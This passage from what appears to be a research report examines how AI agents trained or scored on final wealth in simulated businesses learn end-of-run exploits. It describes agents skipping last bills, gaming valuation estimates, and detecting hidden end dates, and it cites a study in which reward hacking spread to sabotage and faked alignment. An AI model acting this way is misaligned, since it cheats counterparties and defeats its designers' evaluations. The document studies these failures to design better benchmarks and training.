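An agent's first defection can also come early for reasons unrelated to the end of the game. In a separate test with 30-round games, Qwen3-8B reasoned in round 3 that if its opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 4p + 1. It defected because the second amount is always larger. That calculation treats the round as if it were the only one. Working backward from round 30 would also lead to defection in round 3, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of reasoning.

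Jung and colleagues also told two of the five agents to stay cooperative and not to exploit the final rounds. The other three agents then first defected about 0.6 rounds later on average among models trained to reason at length, but about 1.4 rounds earlier among ordinary instruction-following models. The delay was 1.3 rounds for Qwen3-8B and close to zero for Olmo 3.

The weights never changed in this experiment, so the models could learn only from the record in the prompt. The results are relevant to an agent that reads logs of its past runs, but they don't show what thousands of weight updates would do.

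Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. All of them drifted towards defection, and they ended up defecting more than people usually do in the laboratory. In a later comparison using standard training, the average reward was exactly 1 point a round, which is what players get if both defect every time.

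Backward induction predicts this outcome, but the end of the game probably didn't cause it. Piche and colleagues report that it made no difference whether training games had a fixed or a random length. A more likely cause is that each copy treats the other's behaviour as given, in which case defecting earns more in any round. An agent that has learned to defect from round 1 has no cooperation left to withdraw in round 10, so this kind of training can hide an end effect completely.

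### The missing measurement

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes training language models on simulated economies to teach them pricing, inventory control and credit allocation. But the closest training studies don't show whether agents learn to exploit the last week, because they use different rewards or measure other things.

Long and colleagues used the setting closest to a business. They trained Qwen-3 4B on the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. The firms pay for holding stock and for orders they can't fill. Training reduced the average cost of a 25-week game from 1,585 to 952 and halved the relative variation between runs. However, the agents were rewarded for low costs throughout the game, not for final wealth, and the game had no bills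 that they could leave unpaid.

The Beer Game could still reveal an end effect. A shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive, so a retailer's order in week 24 or 25 arrives too late to affect its own costs but still affects the wholesaler, which has to fill it. An agent trained on its own costs has no reason to order sensibly in those weeks. Long and colleagues focus on total costs and on how consistent orders are between runs. Neither would show whether the trained agents ordered carelessly in the final weeks.

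A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same 365-day business. One copy's reward would be its cash balance on the last day, and the other's would be that balance minus any unpaid bills. The experimenters would save both models at regular intervals during training, test them on fresh runs, and record what share of due bills they left unpaid at each point in the year. If only the copy rewarded for its cash balance stopped paying near day 365, and it did so more often as training went on, the reward would be the clear cause. The experimenters should also run the same tests on the original model, in case it skipped bills before training.

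### Would the habit carry over to work without an end date?

The strongest reason to expect a wider effect comes from research on reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In a study published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, although the training hadn't rewarded any of these.

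The same research found that when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct went away. One interpretation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is the kind of agent that misbehaves, while a model that cheats with permission learns only how to play a particular game. By that reasoning, an agent told that nothing matters except its final bank balance might learn to skip the last bill without becoming less honest elsewhere. The risk of wider dishonesty would be greater for an agent told to run the business responsibly but rewarded only for the balance.

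There is also a good argument that agents trained this way would default only near an end date. A programming cheat earns a reward whenever it works, but skipping a bill improves the score only near the end. In the earlier example of weekly $400 invoices, an agent that defaulted in week 26 finished $900 worse off than one that always paid. The training that rewards default in week 52 therefore penalizes it in week 26. A business with no end date is much more like week 26, when the agent has learned to pay.

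Tran and Yu's experiments provide some support for this view. Four training runs learned the price war after Tran and Yu forced it, and in three of them the models used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. Other habits carried over to settings where they no longer made sense. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to charge their cost plus half a unit of currency. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the models still added half a unit, which was now far too little. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, and they kept doing so when paired with a copy of themselves that wouldn't have responded to a price cut.

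A habit plausibly stays narrow when training rewards the model for telling situations apart. The currency never changed during training, so the model was never rewarded for adjusting its markup to it. In a simulated business, training does reward treating the last week differently from the rest of the year. But these were very small models choosing prices, and a larger model that reasons in words might generalize more broadly from the same rewards.

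Even if the model learns to distinguish early from late, it may not learn that the date is what matters, because in training the end of the year is also when suppliers can no longer retaliate. A model could learn "don't pay when the run is about to end" or "don't pay when this supplier can't do anything about it", and both rules would earn the same reward. They would lead to different behaviour in a real company. A business with no end date still has contracts that expire, suppliers it will use only once and customers who are moving away. An agent following the second, broader rule would pay its regular suppliers on time and cheat the ones it didn't expect to deal with again.

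The two models from the proposed experiment could help tell these rules apart. After training, each would run a business with no end date, in which a supplier the business owes money announces that it will close next week. If the model trained on its cash balance pays everyone except that supplier, while the other model pays everyone, the first has learned to take advantage of people who can't respond. If both pay that supplier, but the first still skips bills when a run has a stated last day, the habit is probably tied to the date.

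## Does a random or hidden end date remove the incentive?

A random end date gives an agent a reason to keep paying its regular suppliers, provided the chance that the run is about to end always stays low. Debts left at the end still don't count toward the score. If the agent knows the latest possible end date, it will still default near that date, and may do so earlier than it would with a fixed end date. Hiding the date helps only if the agent can't work it out.

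### A constant chance of ending

Suppose a run has the same chance h of ending after every week, however long it has lasted. This chance is the hazard. In the example of the $400 invoices, an agent that pays this week's bill gets nothing more if the run then ends. With probability 1 − h, it trades for another week, makes $50 and faces the same choice again. If V is what an agent that always pays can still expect to gain, then

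V = (1 − h)(50 + V), which gives V = 50(1 − h)/h

Defaulting keeps $400 and ends the trade. Paying is at least as good when 50(1 − h)/h is at least 400, which means h is at most 1/9. Planning to default next week instead also gains the agent nothing, because that plan is worth 450(1 − h) and the comparison with 400 will be the same next week. A run that lasts 52 weeks on average has a hazard of 1/52, so paying is worth $2,550 at every date.

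The same formula describes a business that never closes, run by an agent that values each week at 1 − h times the week before. Game theorists routinely use this equivalence. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) weights the payoff from round t of an endless game by pᵗ(1 − p), where p corresponds to 1 − h. It notes that players can sustain cooperation in every round of a prisoner's dilemma if p is high enough. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains that players who face a constant chance of ending can never be certain that they are in the last round. If the agent also has a discount factor γ, its combined discount factor is γ(1 − h), and paying is best when this is at least 8/9.

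A supplier that can reason ahead may benefit too, because without a known last week it has no starting point for reasoning backward to refuse credit in every earlier week. The supplier can safely give credit to a buyer that has always paid and refuse it to one that has defaulted. But a supplier that expects default will still refuse everyone, so a random end date makes trade on credit possible but doesn't guarantee it.

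The agent's only reason to pay a supplier is the prospect of future trade. At a hazard of 1/52, it would still default on a single bill of more than $2,550, or on any bill from a supplier about to close. It also has a reason to seek late payment dates throughout the run, because the run may end before it has to pay. If a run lasts 365 days on average, the chance of this is 8 per cent for a 30-day bill and 22 per cent for a 90-day bill.

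### A known latest date

Designers often draw the end from a fixed range instead, such as any week from 49 to 56. If every week in the range is equally likely, the hazard rises as the weeks pass. With m possible final weeks left, including the present one, it is 1/m. The value of having an invoice in hand is then

U(m) = max(400, (1 − 1/m)(50 + U(m − 1))), with U(1) = 400

| Possible final weeks left | Chance that this is the last | Value of paying now | Best choice |
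|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $0 | Default |
| 2 | 50% | $225 | Default |
| 5 | 20% | $360 | Default |
| 8 | 12.5% | $393.75 | Default |
| 9 | 11.1% | $400 | Either |
| 10 | 10% | $405 | Pay |
| 20 | 5% | $565 | Pay |

The agent defaults once the run could end that week and eight or fewer possible final weeks remain. If the final week can be any from 49 to 56, it pays in week 48, because the run can't end yet, and defaults in week 49. With a fixed end in week 52, it would have paid for three more weeks, so the random date makes its behaviour worse without reducing the number of runs in which it defaults.

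A wide range works better. If the end can fall anywhere from week 27 to week 77, the agent plans to default in week 70. Only 8 of the 51 possible runs last that long, so it defaults in 16 per cent of runs instead of all of them. This assumes that the supplier doesn't look ahead. If it does, it will refuse credit in week 77, so the agent does best to default in week 76. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier week, back to week 1, as it does with a fixed end.

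Even a run with a constant hazard usually has a hard cap, because somebody has to pay for the computing. Suppose the hazard is 1/52 and the agent knows the cap. It defaults only in the cap week, because paying is still worth $441 the week before. The harm depends on how many runs reach the cap, which is 37 per cent with a cap at week 52, 14 per cent at week 104, and below 1 per cent at week 260. A distant cap therefore does little damage when suppliers follow fixed rules, although cooperation would still unravel backward from the cap if a supplier had perfect foresight.

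### Early cash counts more

A random end also changes what a final-wealth score rewards. Let C(t) be the agent's cash on day t, and let h now be the daily hazard. The run ends on day t with probability h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected score is

h·C(1) + h(1 − h)·C(2) + h(1 − h)²·C(3) + …

This is a weighted average of the agent's cash on every possible end day, with the most weight on the earliest days. Equivalently, it is the starting cash plus the sum of each day's cash flow times the chance that the run lasts until that day. The agent is still scored only once, but on average the score works like a discounted sum of daily profits.

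At a hazard of 1/365, a dollar that arrives a year from now counts for about 37 cents. Suppose an agent can spend $1,000 today and get $1,500 back in 300 days. In a fixed 365-day run, it should accept at any time in the first 65 days. With the random end, the $1,500 is worth only about $659, so it should always decline. For a dollar a year away to count for 90 cents, which is closer to how an ordinary business would value it, the run would have to last about nine and a half years on average.

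A random end date does less harm to investments that keep paying. The 60-day research project from the earlier example is worth about $31,000 on any day of the random run, slightly more than on the first day of a fixed 365-day run, because some random runs go on much longer. A random end date therefore discourages slow one-off investments throughout the run, but it stops the agent from abandoning investments that keep paying near the end.

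A random end date also mostly removes wind-down. If CEO Arena had a 1-in-500 chance of ending each day and a unit of its cheapest product took ten days to sell, buying one would earn the agent $13.37 on average, compared with $14 if the sale were certain. The agent would therefore have reason to restock every day.

### People facing random endings

Experiments on people generally support the theory, though the effect depends on the design. In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemma games that ended at random with games of a known length equal to the random games' average. People cooperated more when the end was random, and more still when the chance of continuing was higher. Matching the average length matters because people may cooperate more in longer games regardless of how they end.

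Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found a weaker effect in 2012. They compared a known end, an undisclosed end and random ends, and found no significant difference in average cooperation. Behaviour near the end could still differ without changing the average much, because the last two rounds of a 22-round game contain only about a tenth of the choices.

In 2017 Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel tested a method called block random termination. Players complete a block of rounds before learning whether the game ended during it, and only the rounds up to the end count towards their pay. This gives the experimenter at least one full block of choices from every game. Incentives from future rounds still influenced behaviour under this method, but ordinary random endings produced more cooperation. A business simulator could do the same by running for 90 days at a time and then revealing whether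 an earlier day's balance was the one scored.

### Language models told the odds

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and scripted strategies, varying the chance that a game would end after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and all 24 players played one another in each phase. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, while weak ones could die out. The prompt included the chance of the game ending after each round and an instruction to maximize total score.

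The tournament used the payoffs from Affonso's basic game, which gives each player 3 points when both cooperate and gives a lone defector 5. Ignoring the tournament's cap of 30 rounds, a player facing tit-for-tat earns on average 3/h points by always cooperating and 5 + (1 − h)/h by always defecting.

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperating against tit-for-tat | Always defecting against tit-for-tat | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
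|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour changed in the direction theory predicts, and it almost stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer worthwhile. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, it never defected first in 194 decisions, and it died out after two phases. In one explanation, it cited this chance but chose to cooperate because doing so might build trust. A designer can't assume that every model will respond to a stated chance of ending.

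Models that do respond may overreact. When each round has a 25 per cent chance of being the last, an average of three more will follow. But in one game Gemini cited that 25 per cent figure as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", although its opponent's two earlier defections also influenced the decision. In a sample of its explanations from games with this ending probability, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 per cent of the rounds where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6 per cent of those where it didn't. Thinking about the end may have led it to defect, or it may have mentioned the end to justify defecting.

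The rates don't isolate the effect of the hazard, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and the mix of opponents changed as strategies died out. The models are also several generations old. The tournaments didn't include games with a known last round. Games were capped at 30 rounds, and about 4.7 per cent of those at the lowest hazard would reach the cap, but the prompt as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it didn't mention the cap, so the models had no reason to defect there.

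*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used both a fixed 50 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, but its reported results don't compare the two. Even if they did, the random games would last only 20 rounds on average, so any difference could come from the length. The closest evidence is still that Teo's largest model was more generous when told there was a chance of continuing. But that model had no last-round drop for a random end to remove, so the extra generosity must have another cause.

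A newer experiment shows that an agent can fail to cooperate even when a random end makes cooperation worthwhile. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other for 200 guaranteed rounds, then with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and encouraged each player to expect it from the other. In rounds 190 to 200 of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players never both cooperated when they chose an action directly or when they first predicted the opponent's next move.

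A third method made the model guess the opponent's whole strategy and then simulated several possible replies over future rounds. With this method, both players cooperated in 99.5 per cent of those late rounds. If cooperation had broken down in round 200 of all 20 games, the figure would have been about 91 per cent, so the agents didn't treat the end of the guaranteed period as the end of the game. The explicit planning seems to have made the difference. An agent that considers only its next move won't value future trade, whether the end is fixed or random.

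### Hiding the date

A designer can also keep the end date fixed and not tell the agent. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does this in a game where two agents choose each period whether to attack. The game stops at the first attack or after ten periods, but the agents don't know about the limit. This keeps the maximum length equal across runs, but the agents have to form their own beliefs about when the game will end.

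Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that they had misdescribed a hidden horizon in their earlier paper. That paper described prisoner's dilemmas whose length varied randomly between 7 and 15 rounds, and said the players knew the upper limit, but all 400 games lasted 15 rounds. The prompt gave the current round number and no information about when the game would end.

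The error changed the meaning of the results. Sustained cooperation looks like a failure to reason if players know the game is limited to 15 rounds, because backward induction then predicts defection throughout. That prediction doesn't apply when players don't know the limit, and cooperation can be a sensible strategy.

The recorded games also seemed to show a late decline in cooperation, to 76 per cent. Most of this decline came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used up the limit before answering in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the software recorded each empty reply as a defection. The earlier paper had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only real replies, cooperation was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15.

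The corrected figures show no sign of a collapse at the hidden end, unlike Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 54 per cent to zero in Affonso's games with a known last round. But the two experiments used different models, and players in the hidden-end games could exchange promises before each move. Running the same models with and without a stated end would be a fairer test.

In a simulated business, an agent might discover a hidden date in many ways:

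- **The calendar.** A run that begins on 1 January invites the guess that it will end on 31 December.
- **Counters.** A turn number reveals how much time has passed, which is enough for an agent that has trained on runs of equal length.
- **Computing limits.** An agent that knew the message limit in the original Vending-Bench could count its messages, or see the end coming from its remaining token budget.
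- **The simulated world.** Delivery deadlines in CEO Arena never fall after day 500, so an agent could notice the pattern even if the prompt left out the end date.
- **Published descriptions.** A model may recognize Vending-Bench 2 from its training data and recall that it lasts 365 days.

Removing the date from the prompt doesn't fix any of these. A designer could look for leaks by training a simple program to predict the days remaining from everything the agent can see. If the episode ends at random, with the same chance of ending each day, the program can't do better than giving the same estimate every day. If the program does do better, the agent may be able to as well.

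A leak doesn't always make default worthwhile, because the agent may be wrong about the end date. Suppose an agent in week 52 suspects that the run will end that week, but expects that if it doesn't, it will have a 1/52 chance of ending each week. If the agent pays and the run continues, it can expect another $2,600. It should therefore default only if it is at least 85 per cent sure of its guess. An agent that is certain the run will stop within a few weeks, as in the narrow-range case, needs much less confidence about the exact week.

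### The cost of unequal runs

Random lengths make scores much noisier. Suppose a business earns $100 a day, and its run has an equal chance of ending each day it is still running, with an average length of 365 days. The average gain is $36,500, but the standard deviation is almost as large. About one run in ten will stop within 38 days, and one in ten will last more than 839. An average over five runs, as in Vending-Bench 2, would have a standard error of about 45 per cent of the true figure, even if the agent behaved identically every time.

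Experimenters can reduce this noise by drawing the lengths in advance and giving every agent the same set. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) did this with 520 students, who each played 20 games with a 1-in-4 chance of ending after every round. It matched game lengths across conditions, so a chance run of long games couldn't favour one condition. The equivalent for a simulated business would be to run every model for the same unannounced lengths.

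The same problem is worse in training because GRPO compares runs within a group. If lengths vary freely in the example above, most of the difference in score between eight runs comes from how long each lasted. Skipping a $400 bill would change a run's advantage by only about 0.01. That much noise would make the exploit hard to learn, but it would have the same effect on good business decisions.

Giving all eight runs in a group the same secret length removes most of that noise but creates another problem. Suppose one run defaults on a $400 bill, the other seven keep paying, and nothing else differs. If fewer than eight weeks of trade follow, the defaulting run finishes ahead and gets an advantage of +2.65. If more than eight follow, it finishes behind and gets −2.65. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this penalty is the same whether the run finishes $50 or $2,000 behind.

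The algorithm therefore responds to how often default wins, when it should respond to the average gain. At a weekly hazard of 1/10, paying is worth $450 on average, more than the $400 from defaulting. But default wins whenever fewer than eight weeks follow, which happens in 57 per cent of cases, so training would push the model towards default. At a hazard of 1/52, this happens in only 14 per cent of cases, and training would push the model towards paying. A trainer could avoid the problem by keeping the hazard well below 1/9 or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

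A guaranteed minimum length offers a compromise. If a run always lasts 52 weeks and then has a 1-in-20 chance of ending after each week, its average length is 71 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 19. With a constant chance of ending from the start and the same average length, the standard deviation would be about 70. The agent would still pay ordinary $400 bills throughout, because it can always expect at least 19 more weeks of trade. But its incentive to default on larger bills grows once the guaranteed period is over, because future trade is then worth only $950.

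How low the hazard must be after the guaranteed period depends on the payoffs. The 25 per cent used in the Qwen experiment was low enough to support cooperation at that game's payoffs. In the invoice example, the same hazard would leave an average of three more weeks of trade, worth $150, which is too little to stop the agent from defaulting in the last guaranteed week.

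## Does counting the value of the business after the end remove it?

Counting the value of the business after the end removes the incentive only to the extent that the estimate of that value is accurate. If the score subtracts unpaid bills, the agent gains nothing from the $400 default, even though it still knows the date the run stops. Goodwill is much harder to price, and an agent can inflate whatever raises the estimate.

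The corrected score for a final state s is

F(s) + C(s)

where F(s) is the final wealth, as before, and C(s) is the continuation value, an estimate of what that state would be worth if the business went on. The agent then reasons backward from V_T(s) = F(s) + C(s). If the estimate were exact, the best action on every day would be the same as in a business with no last day. A continuation value is therefore meant to change the best plan, unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves it as it was.

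An error in the estimated value of the business after the end does no harm if it is the same for every final state, because the agent only compares final states with one another. If every estimate is $1,000 too high, the best plan stays the same. An error does harm when it hides a difference between final states, for example by giving the same value to a business whose supplier still delivers and one whose supplier has stopped.

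A designer can supply the estimate in four ways: subtract unpaid debts and open refunds, count stock and equipment at salvage value, simulate a run-off period, or have the learning algorithm estimate the future from experience. The table applies each method to the last $400 invoice, and also shows what happens if the score includes only the value of the supplier's future trade. The agent has already sold the goods, and the amounts are relative to the cash it would have after paying the invoice.

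| What the score takes into account besides cash | Pay the last bill | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $400 |
| Stock and equipment at salvage value | $0 | $400 |
| Unpaid debts | $0 | $0 |
| The supplier's trade for k more weeks | $50 × k | $400 |
| A run-off period in which the supplier collects the debt and a $5 late fee | $0 | −$5 |
| A correct learned estimate, with a weekly discount factor of 0.99 | $4,950 | $400 |

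### Bills, refunds and money on its way

Subtracting the debt makes paying and skipping equal, so the agent gains nothing by defaulting but also has no reason to pay. Adding a late fee gives it one. In the earlier example of eight training runs, two of which skipped a $400 bill, subtracting the bill would leave all eight with the same reward, and GRPO would push the model in neither direction. With a $1 late fee, the defaulting runs would get an advantage of −1.73 and the paying runs +0.58, the same sizes as before but with the signs reversed. If luck also moved the final balances by hundreds of dollars, a $1 fee would have almost no effect.

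The score has to subtract bills that aren't due yet as well as overdue ones. Otherwise an agent can agree to pay after the run is over, as the coffee roasters did. Subtracting unpaid bills also deters default earlier in the year, because a bill skipped in week 26 is still a debt in week 52. But this works only if the score can fall below zero. Suppose an agent has $300 and owes $2,000. If the simulator records every insolvent business as worth zero, the agent loses nothing by borrowing another $2,000 and gambling with it.

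Valuing the relationship without subtracting the debt is a weaker correction. Each further week of trade is worth $50, so the estimate has to count at least nine weeks to exceed the $400, and more than 40 to exceed a $2,000 bill. A designer could value the trade indefinitely, but at a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year that comes to roughly $24,650, more than nine times what the agent earns from this supplier in a year. The score would then depend mostly on the designer's estimate rather than on what the agent did in the simulation.

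The value of the business at the end also includes money customers owe it. Wodecki and colleagues give an example in which a factory assembles four monitors one period late, so the customer pays after the run ends. Final cash falls by 208, from 1,172 to 964. Of this, 200 is payment the factory has yet to receive, and only the remaining 8, the penalty for late delivery, is a real loss. A cash-only score would make the delay look 26 times as costly as it was and give the agent a strong reason to rush goods out before the end.

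Refunds are harder to count than invoices. An agent can record a valid request as refused, so the simulator needs its own list of refunds owed. Some customers will also discover faults only after the last day. A designer could subtract the usual share of recent sales, say 2 per cent, to cover these later refunds, but an agent that sold unusually bad goods in the final week would lose the same share as an honest one.

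### What leftover stock is worth

Counting salvage value doesn't discourage the agent from leaving the invoice unpaid, because the agent has already sold the goods. It can even make default more attractive. If the score counts stock at half price but ignores debts, the agent can add $200 to its score by taking one more $400 delivery on credit on the last day.

Salvage value is also the wrong price for a business that is supposed to continue. Suppose a can of drink costs $1 to buy and would sell for 30 cents in a clearance sale. If the shop will open again tomorrow, the can is worth about $1 to it, because it can buy one can fewer. An agent credited with 30 cents for each leftover can will still run down its stock, though a little less than an agent credited with nothing.

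Production planners have dealt with this problem for decades. They often plan only a few weeks ahead because forecasts get worse with distance, and a model that stops after those weeks assigns no value to stock left at the end. Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng (2001), in *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, call the resulting mistakes end-effects. Grinold (1983), in *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects*, compared four ways to reduce them, particularly for energy planning. The best of the four, the dual equilibrium procedure, was too complicated for planners to adopt easily. Engineers do something similar in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first move and plans again. They add a terminal cost, which penalizes plans that leave the machine in a bad state at the end of the stretch.

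van den Heuvel and Wagelmans (2002), in *A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, provide a case with numbers. A factory must supply 100 units a period. Each production run costs 800 to set up, and each unit left in stock costs 1 a period. The cheapest lasting plan is to make 400 units every four periods. That costs 800 for the setup and 300 + 200 + 100 for storage, or 350 a period. A planner that looks only two periods ahead makes 200 units every two periods instead, which costs 450 a period, or 28.57 per cent more.

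The correction by Fisher and colleagues gives the plan a credit for leftover stock of I units:

V(I) = K − (h/2D)(Q − I)²

Here K is the setup cost, h the storage cost per unit, D the demand per period, and Q = √(2KD/h) the most economical batch, which is 400 units. Making 400 units costs 1,300 over the two periods and leaves 200 units, which earn a credit of 600. The net cost is 700, or 350 per period. Making 200 units costs 900 and earns no credit. The planner therefore chooses 400, and the excess cost falls from 28.57 per cent to zero.

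Crediting a plan with the value of the business after its end can also raise costs. When demand varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a three-period planner with this credit spent 15.58 per cent more than the best possible plan, compared with 5.30 per cent more without it. With a five-period plan, the credit reduced the excess from 3.37 to 0.47 per cent. Each figure is an average over eight simulated histories.

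Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans also tried a simpler remedy, extending the plan to the real end using expected demand. In the most seasonal case, a planner that knew three periods of actual demand had an excess of 4.34 per cent with the extension and 17.99 per cent with the credit. They argue that much of the credit's advantage over older methods came from its use of information about future demand. Similarly, if a shop's run stops just before its busiest season, a formula based on average sales would undervalue a full storeroom.

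The size of the credit also matters. Wodecki and colleagues tested two planners that looked only a few periods ahead in a ten-period run. Both knew in advance that they couldn't buy chips in periods 3 to 6. One valued stock at the end of its planning window at 1.01 times replacement cost. It delivered 28 of 40 monitors on time and earned 1,131. The other valued stock at 1.20 times replacement cost, delivered all 40 and earned 1,732. A planner that looked ahead to the end of the run earned slightly more, 1,766, because the 1.20 planner had bought chips it never used. With lower storage charges, the 1.01 planner also delivered all 40, so no single multiplier is right for every factory.

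A planner that looks only a few periods ahead usually carries out just the start of each plan before making a new one, but an agent in a fixed-length episode carries out its whole plan, including the last days.

### Letting the consequences arrive

A run-off period replaces part of the estimate with more simulation. After the agent's last decision and before scoring, the simulator pays due bills from the account and lets customers return faulty goods and suppliers collect overdue debts.

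If new orders stop on day 365, as they do in MerchantBench, the run-off settles old obligations but leaves goodwill out of the score. A designer can include goodwill by having a caretaker, such as a fixed rule for ordering and pricing, keep the business open. Lost customers and offended suppliers then reduce sales that still count toward the score. Over nine or more extra weeks, the lost trade would outweigh the $400 even if the supplier never recovered the debt. Those weeks take little computation when the caretaker and the counterparties all follow simple rules, and considerably more when language models write the emails.

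### Bootstrapping at a cut-off

A learning algorithm can also estimate the future reward itself. Pardo and colleagues' method for this distinguishes episodes that truly end from those that the simulator cuts off. A robot that falls over or a business that goes bankrupt can earn no further reward, but a healthy robot that the simulator stops after 300 steps could have earned plenty more. Cutting runs short to start new ones is useful because it shows the learner more varied situations, but treating the cut as a real end is a mistake.

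Their method, partial-episode bootstrapping, works as follows:

1. The learner keeps an estimate v(s) of the reward still to come from each state s.
2. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it moves v(s) towards the target r + γ·v(s′).
3. If that step truly ended the episode, the target is r alone.
4. If the time limit stopped the episode, the target is still r + γ·v(s′), and the simulator then resets.

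An algorithm without the fourth rule uses r alone at every time limit. It learns from some visits that a healthy state has a future and from others that the same state has none, and settles on an inaccurate average. With the rule, the value of a state on day t is

v(s) = E[ rewards up to the cut-off + γ^(T−t) · v(final state) ]

This equation holds wherever the designer puts the cut-off, so if the estimates are accurate, the date no longer affects which action is best.

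Suppose the agent's reward is each week's change in cash, with γ at 0.99. If it pays the last invoice, it can expect $50 a week for as long as the trade lasts, which is worth $4,950 after discounting. If it skips the invoice, it gets $400 and the trade ends. Without bootstrapping, paying is worth $0 and skipping is worth $400. Bootstrapping corrects this only if v distinguishes a supplier that still delivers from one that has stopped. If v assigns both states the same value, skipping the invoice is again $400 better.

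Pardo and colleagues tested the method in the three-step grid world described earlier. The agent with bootstrapping learned to always head for the 50-point goal, while a standard agent went for the nearest goal. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent with bootstrapping did far better than the standard one.

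*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) confirmed the benefit with a different learning algorithm and ten repetitions of each experiment. The gain was largest for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a running one, which reached the time limit more readily than the others. This is expected, because the fourth rule never applies to a robot that falls over first. Reda and colleagues also observed that researchers often overlooked this choice or left it out of their papers. These experiments are old and concern simulated bodies, so they are evidence that the method can make short training runs suit a longer task, but not that it makes an agent pay its debts.

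Bootstrapping at the cut-off can fail if the remaining time is an input to v. The algorithm then needs an estimate for a healthy business with zero days left, but no run continues from that point, so it never learns what such a state is worth. A designer who bootstraps at the cut-off should therefore leave the remaining time out of v's inputs.

### When the only reward is the final balance

None of the tasks that Pardo and colleagues used gives its only reward at the time limit, and tasks that do need more care. Suppose a shop ends the year with $5,000. If the algorithm treats the year's end as a mere cut-off and withholds the reward, no run earns any reward, and an estimate of zero for every state fits the data perfectly. If it gives the $5,000 as a reward and adds an estimate of next year's final balance, it counts the $5,000 twice, because next year's balance includes it.

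The solution is to reward the year's gain and have the estimate predict gains in later years. The whole year then acts as one long step. To learn this estimate, the algorithm needs data on what year-old businesses go on to earn, which it can't get if every run starts with $500 and an empty machine. It could start some runs from the saved final states of earlier ones. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for a related reason, since bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and an agent with short runs may never explore enough from a single starting point.

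GRPO doesn't learn a value function, so it has nothing to bootstrap from. A designer who uses it would have to calculate the continuation value separately and add it to each run's reward before comparing the runs.

### Inflating the estimate

Suppose the score adds $100 for every customer the business has on the last day. That may be a fair value for customers who joined in the ordinary way, like the one in the earlier example who brings in $1 a day. But it also replaces one kind of late exploitation with another, because the agent now has a reason to spend up to $99 on signing up anyone, including people who will take a free drink and never return.

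A learned estimate has the same weakness. It might be higher for businesses with many customers because, in its data, those customers came for the product and the businesses tended to earn more later. Once training rewards the agent for a high estimate, the agent can gain customers in ways that don't lead to later profit.

Agents can manipulate the value of stock in the same way. In one planning decision, Wodecki and colleagues changed only the value of leftover stock, from 1.01 to 1.00 times replacement cost. At 1.01 the planner preferred buying 176 chips to buying 32, and at 1.00 it preferred 32. This was a single decision with low storage charges, but any goods valued above their cost can be worth buying just for the valuation. The roasters in CoffeeBench went further and chose their last sales to keep the valuation of their coffee high.

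One defence is to give each additional unit less credit. Antares, a program for simulating electricity systems, does this with the water left in hydropower reservoirs. Without a value on that water, a plan for a single week would use too much of it, because using it would add no cost. The program divides the remaining water into slices, values the bottom slice most because the last reserves are the most useful, and subtracts the total value from the week's costs. Wodecki and colleagues' planners similarly credit leftover stock only up to its expected use. A designer of a simulated business could do the same for customers, or average their number over several months instead of counting them on the last day.

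Valuing assets slightly too low is also safer than valuing them slightly too high. A low value leaves the agent some incentive to wind down the business, which wrongs nobody, while a high value rewards it for buying things the business doesn't need. For debts, too high is safer than too low, because the agent profits from not paying a debt recorded below its full amount.

### Harms missing from the books

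Even an exact continuation value would only give an agent the incentives of a business that stays open, and such businesses sometimes profit from cheating people. A business can cheat a supplier that is about to close without losing any future trade. A customer who never notices an overcharge won't ask for a refund, and the overcharge appears in the accounts as ordinary revenue.

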